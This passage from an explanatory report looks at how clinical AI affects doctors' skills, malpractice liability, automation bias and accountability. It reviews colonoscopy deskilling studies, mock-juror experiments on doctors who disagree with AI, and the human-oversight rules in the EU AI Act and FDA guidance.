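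Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill after the AI was removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the experienced doctors, the share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, their shares before and after the AI period were no different.

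Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had paid less attention but had not lost a skill. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, and its results are compatible with a modest loss, since experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have been as much as 24% lower afterwards.

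Doctors also disagree about whether losing a skill matters. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that years later they no longer needed to. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist quoted in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, thinks AI is different because its performance can change as the world does, so it needs people who can supervise it. For diagnosis, Ahmad's argument seems stronger, at least while hospitals rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

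Neither colonoscopy study asked doctors to state their reasoning. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing only as a topic for future research. Spotting a polyp is also mostly a visual task, and a doctor who misses one has no reasoning about it to write down.

The better evidence comes from studies of learning. Mamede and Schmidt's students did better on new cases a week after structured reflection. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, described in Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, programmers learning a new software library did worse if they left most of the work to an AI than if they took a more active part, though the active ones may simply have been keener to learn. Both results concern people acquiring a skill, and an experienced doctor may need much less practice to keep one. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning doctors who use AI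 to spend a year either writing differentials or confirming with a click, and then comparing their diagnoses on days when the AI is off.

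## How does recorded reasoning affect responsibility and liability?

A written differential shows what a doctor thought before the AI gave its answer, which can help or hurt her if the patient later sues. Mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist for missing a brain bleed if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. But none of the studies described here tested how jurors react to a doctor's written reasons, and neither the EU's AI Act nor current US guidance requires doctors to write any.

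### What a record can show

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove a breach. Whether there was a breach depends on whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision, so the doctor's reasons at the time are directly relevant.

Suppose the doctor sends the breathless woman home with antibiotics, and the woman dies of a clot. A click accepting the AI's suggestion of pneumonia would do little to help the doctor's defence. If the doctor had written "pneumonia; clot less likely, D-dimer negative" before seeing the suggestion, another doctor could testify that this was a reasonable judgement, even though it proved wrong.

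Her notes could also count against her. If she wrote only "pneumonia", a lawyer could argue that she never thought of a clot. It might look even worse if she wrote "pulmonary embolism?" and dropped it after the AI suggested pneumonia, because she would seem to have abandoned the right diagnosis on the software's advice.

Writing nothing may not protect the doctor either. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. If the AI correctly flagged a clot and the doctor disagreed, the record would contain the AI's finding but not her reasons for rejecting it. If the patient then died, an explanation she added afterward would be less convincing than one the software had locked before anyone knew the outcome.

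### One reading or two

In a March 2026 *Nature Health* study, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how the order of work affects blame. They randomly assigned 282 mock jurors to read one of two versions of an invented malpractice case, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a CT scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

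In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and nearly 75% of the mock jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and 53% said so. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference is roughly 11 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

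The second version added an independent first reading and an extra look at the scan, and jurors may have given the radiologist credit for either. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would help show which mattered. If jurors mainly reward the extra look, committing to a diagnosis first offers little legal protection by itself. The radiologist also missed the bleed in both versions, so reading twice reduced the blame without helping the patient. Trials have not shown that committing first makes diagnoses more accurate.

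Since participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the workflow changed their judgements. Real cases could hardly show this, because most settle privately and the rest can take years. But the percentages aren't forecasts of verdicts. The participants read a short description and answered alone, while real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

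### The penalty for disagreeing

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers looked at what happens when a doctor and an AI disagree. *NEJM AI* published it in June 2025, and Bettelheim's November 2026 news report, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, draws on it. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two invented cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

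In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had found it. A correct AI flag therefore raised support for the patient by about 17 points, while a miss by the AI may have lowered it slightly. In the chest case, which Bettelheim describes as a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality.

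The figure for reading twice in the later experiment was 53%, close to the 56% for no AI in this one. Reading first might therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing, but the two experiments were separate and may have asked somewhat different questions.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of its "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein also says that people who know the AI makes errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

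Jurors who hear about a single correct warning could easily overestimate how much weight the doctor should have given it. In the earlier example of software that warns of clots, 98 of 116 alerts were false. A doctor who wrongly dismissed one of the 18 true alerts would want the jury to know about the 98 false ones.

### Judging the same treatment differently

Disagreeing with an AI can look bad even when the doctor follows standard practice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used an invented case in which chemotherapy harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably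 careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

The participants included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US courts usually leave the decision to lay jurors. Here are the average ratings, grouped by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
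| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper gives the 6.07 as "60.07", evidently a misprint.)

US adults rated a physician 0.42 points lower for disagreeing with the AI, whichever dose the physician gave. German physicians gave their lowest rating to a colleague who rejected the AI's standard advice and gave a nonstandard dose. They also gave a slightly lower rating to one who rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose, but that difference could be due to chance. Medical experts may therefore give an AI's recommendation at least as much weight as jurors do.

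These differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and every average is above the midpoint. The analysis left out nearly half of the US adults who took part, because they didn't finish the survey or failed attention checks. The case was about treatment, so a missed diagnosis might produce a different pattern.

### Expecting to justify a decision

Accountability theory predicts that people check the evidence more carefully when they expect to be questioned, because they need an explanation they can defend. Requiring clinicians to record a differential diagnosis could have this effect even if nobody ever sues.

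An experiment described in Skitka's *Automation* shows why checking is needed. Students in a simulated flying task had an automated aid and were told that it could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. On average, they still followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. A later study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), found that people made fewer such errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

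In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable in simulated flights. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation, but they may just have been more careful people. Doctors are more like these pilots than like students because they already answer for their decisions, so an extra reminder of accountability may add little.

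The evidence from students is also limited. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they weren't accountable for their performance.

The effect of accountability may also depend on what people think their audience wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse. When doctors had to justify antibiotic prescriptions in writing, a guideline already favoured the better choice. But a doctor who expects a jury to trust the AI has a reason to agree with it whether or not it is right.

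### Agreeing for protection

Grayson Baird, a researcher in the mock-juror studies, says of the doctor's position, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. The breathless woman's doctor may order a scan mainly to protect herself if an AI flags a clot she doesn't believe is there. That scan could save the woman's life, but doctors who routinely did this would also scan many patients whose alerts were false.

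There is less evidence that doctors defer to AI for legal reasons. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some British radiologists were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with software that prioritised chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable overriding it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports that only two of 65 radiologists trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. However, a radiologist who doesn't trust an AI might still order another scan in case the AI is right.

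A badly designed form could add to the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, a non-clinical experiment, some groups had to type the correct value whenever they flagged an AI error. These groups made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A hospital could at least remove the difference in effort by asking for the same short entry whether or not the doctor agrees with the AI.

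### Dividing responsibility between doctor and AI

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether doctors diagnose better when told who is responsible for the result. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed results from the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician worked through ten written cases, giving a diagnosis and a confidence rating before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. If the advice differed from the diagnosis, the physician could revise.

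The control group received no statement about responsibility. A second group had full responsibility, and a third shared it equally with the AI side. The fourth had "dynamic" responsibility, meaning that physicians saw reminders of accountability when they and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
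| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The gap is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a smaller gap means physicians judged more realistically how often they were right. The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. Equal responsibility significantly widened the gap. Accuracy was also lower with equal responsibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

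It isn't clear why the reminders worked. The dynamic and equal groups both agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, but the dynamic group did best and the equal group did worst, so willingness to follow the AI can't explain the result by itself. The dynamic group may have been better at recognising which advice to follow, but Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

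Each group also had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu say they used simple randomization, but that would produce four groups of exactly 24 only about one time in 1,000, so the survey platform may have filled quotas instead. The physicians faced no real legal risk, and the trial measured the quality of their diagnoses, not how others would judge them. The trial supports prompting physicians at the moment of disagreement, but its reminders didn't require them to write a reason.

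### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article does not require a clinician to record her own diagnosis before seeing the system's, or to explain why she agrees with it. It requires a more active check for one use, remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match separately.

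These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which should include most diagnostic software regulated as a medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the agency does not regulate as a medical device. The guidance, issued on January 29, is not binding, but it interprets criteria set by law. One criterion is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by describing in plain language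 how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the software identify relevant gaps in the patient's information.

A program that suggests diagnoses from the breathless woman's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results could avoid being classed as a medical device, but not if it also analysed her X-ray. Software intended for urgent decisions also remains a medical device, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. This could include much of the software that emergency doctors would use for a suspected clot.

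The review criterion concerns whether the software makes review possible. It doesn't require the clinician to state her reasoning, and the software could meet it even if she clicked "confirm" without reading any of the explanation.
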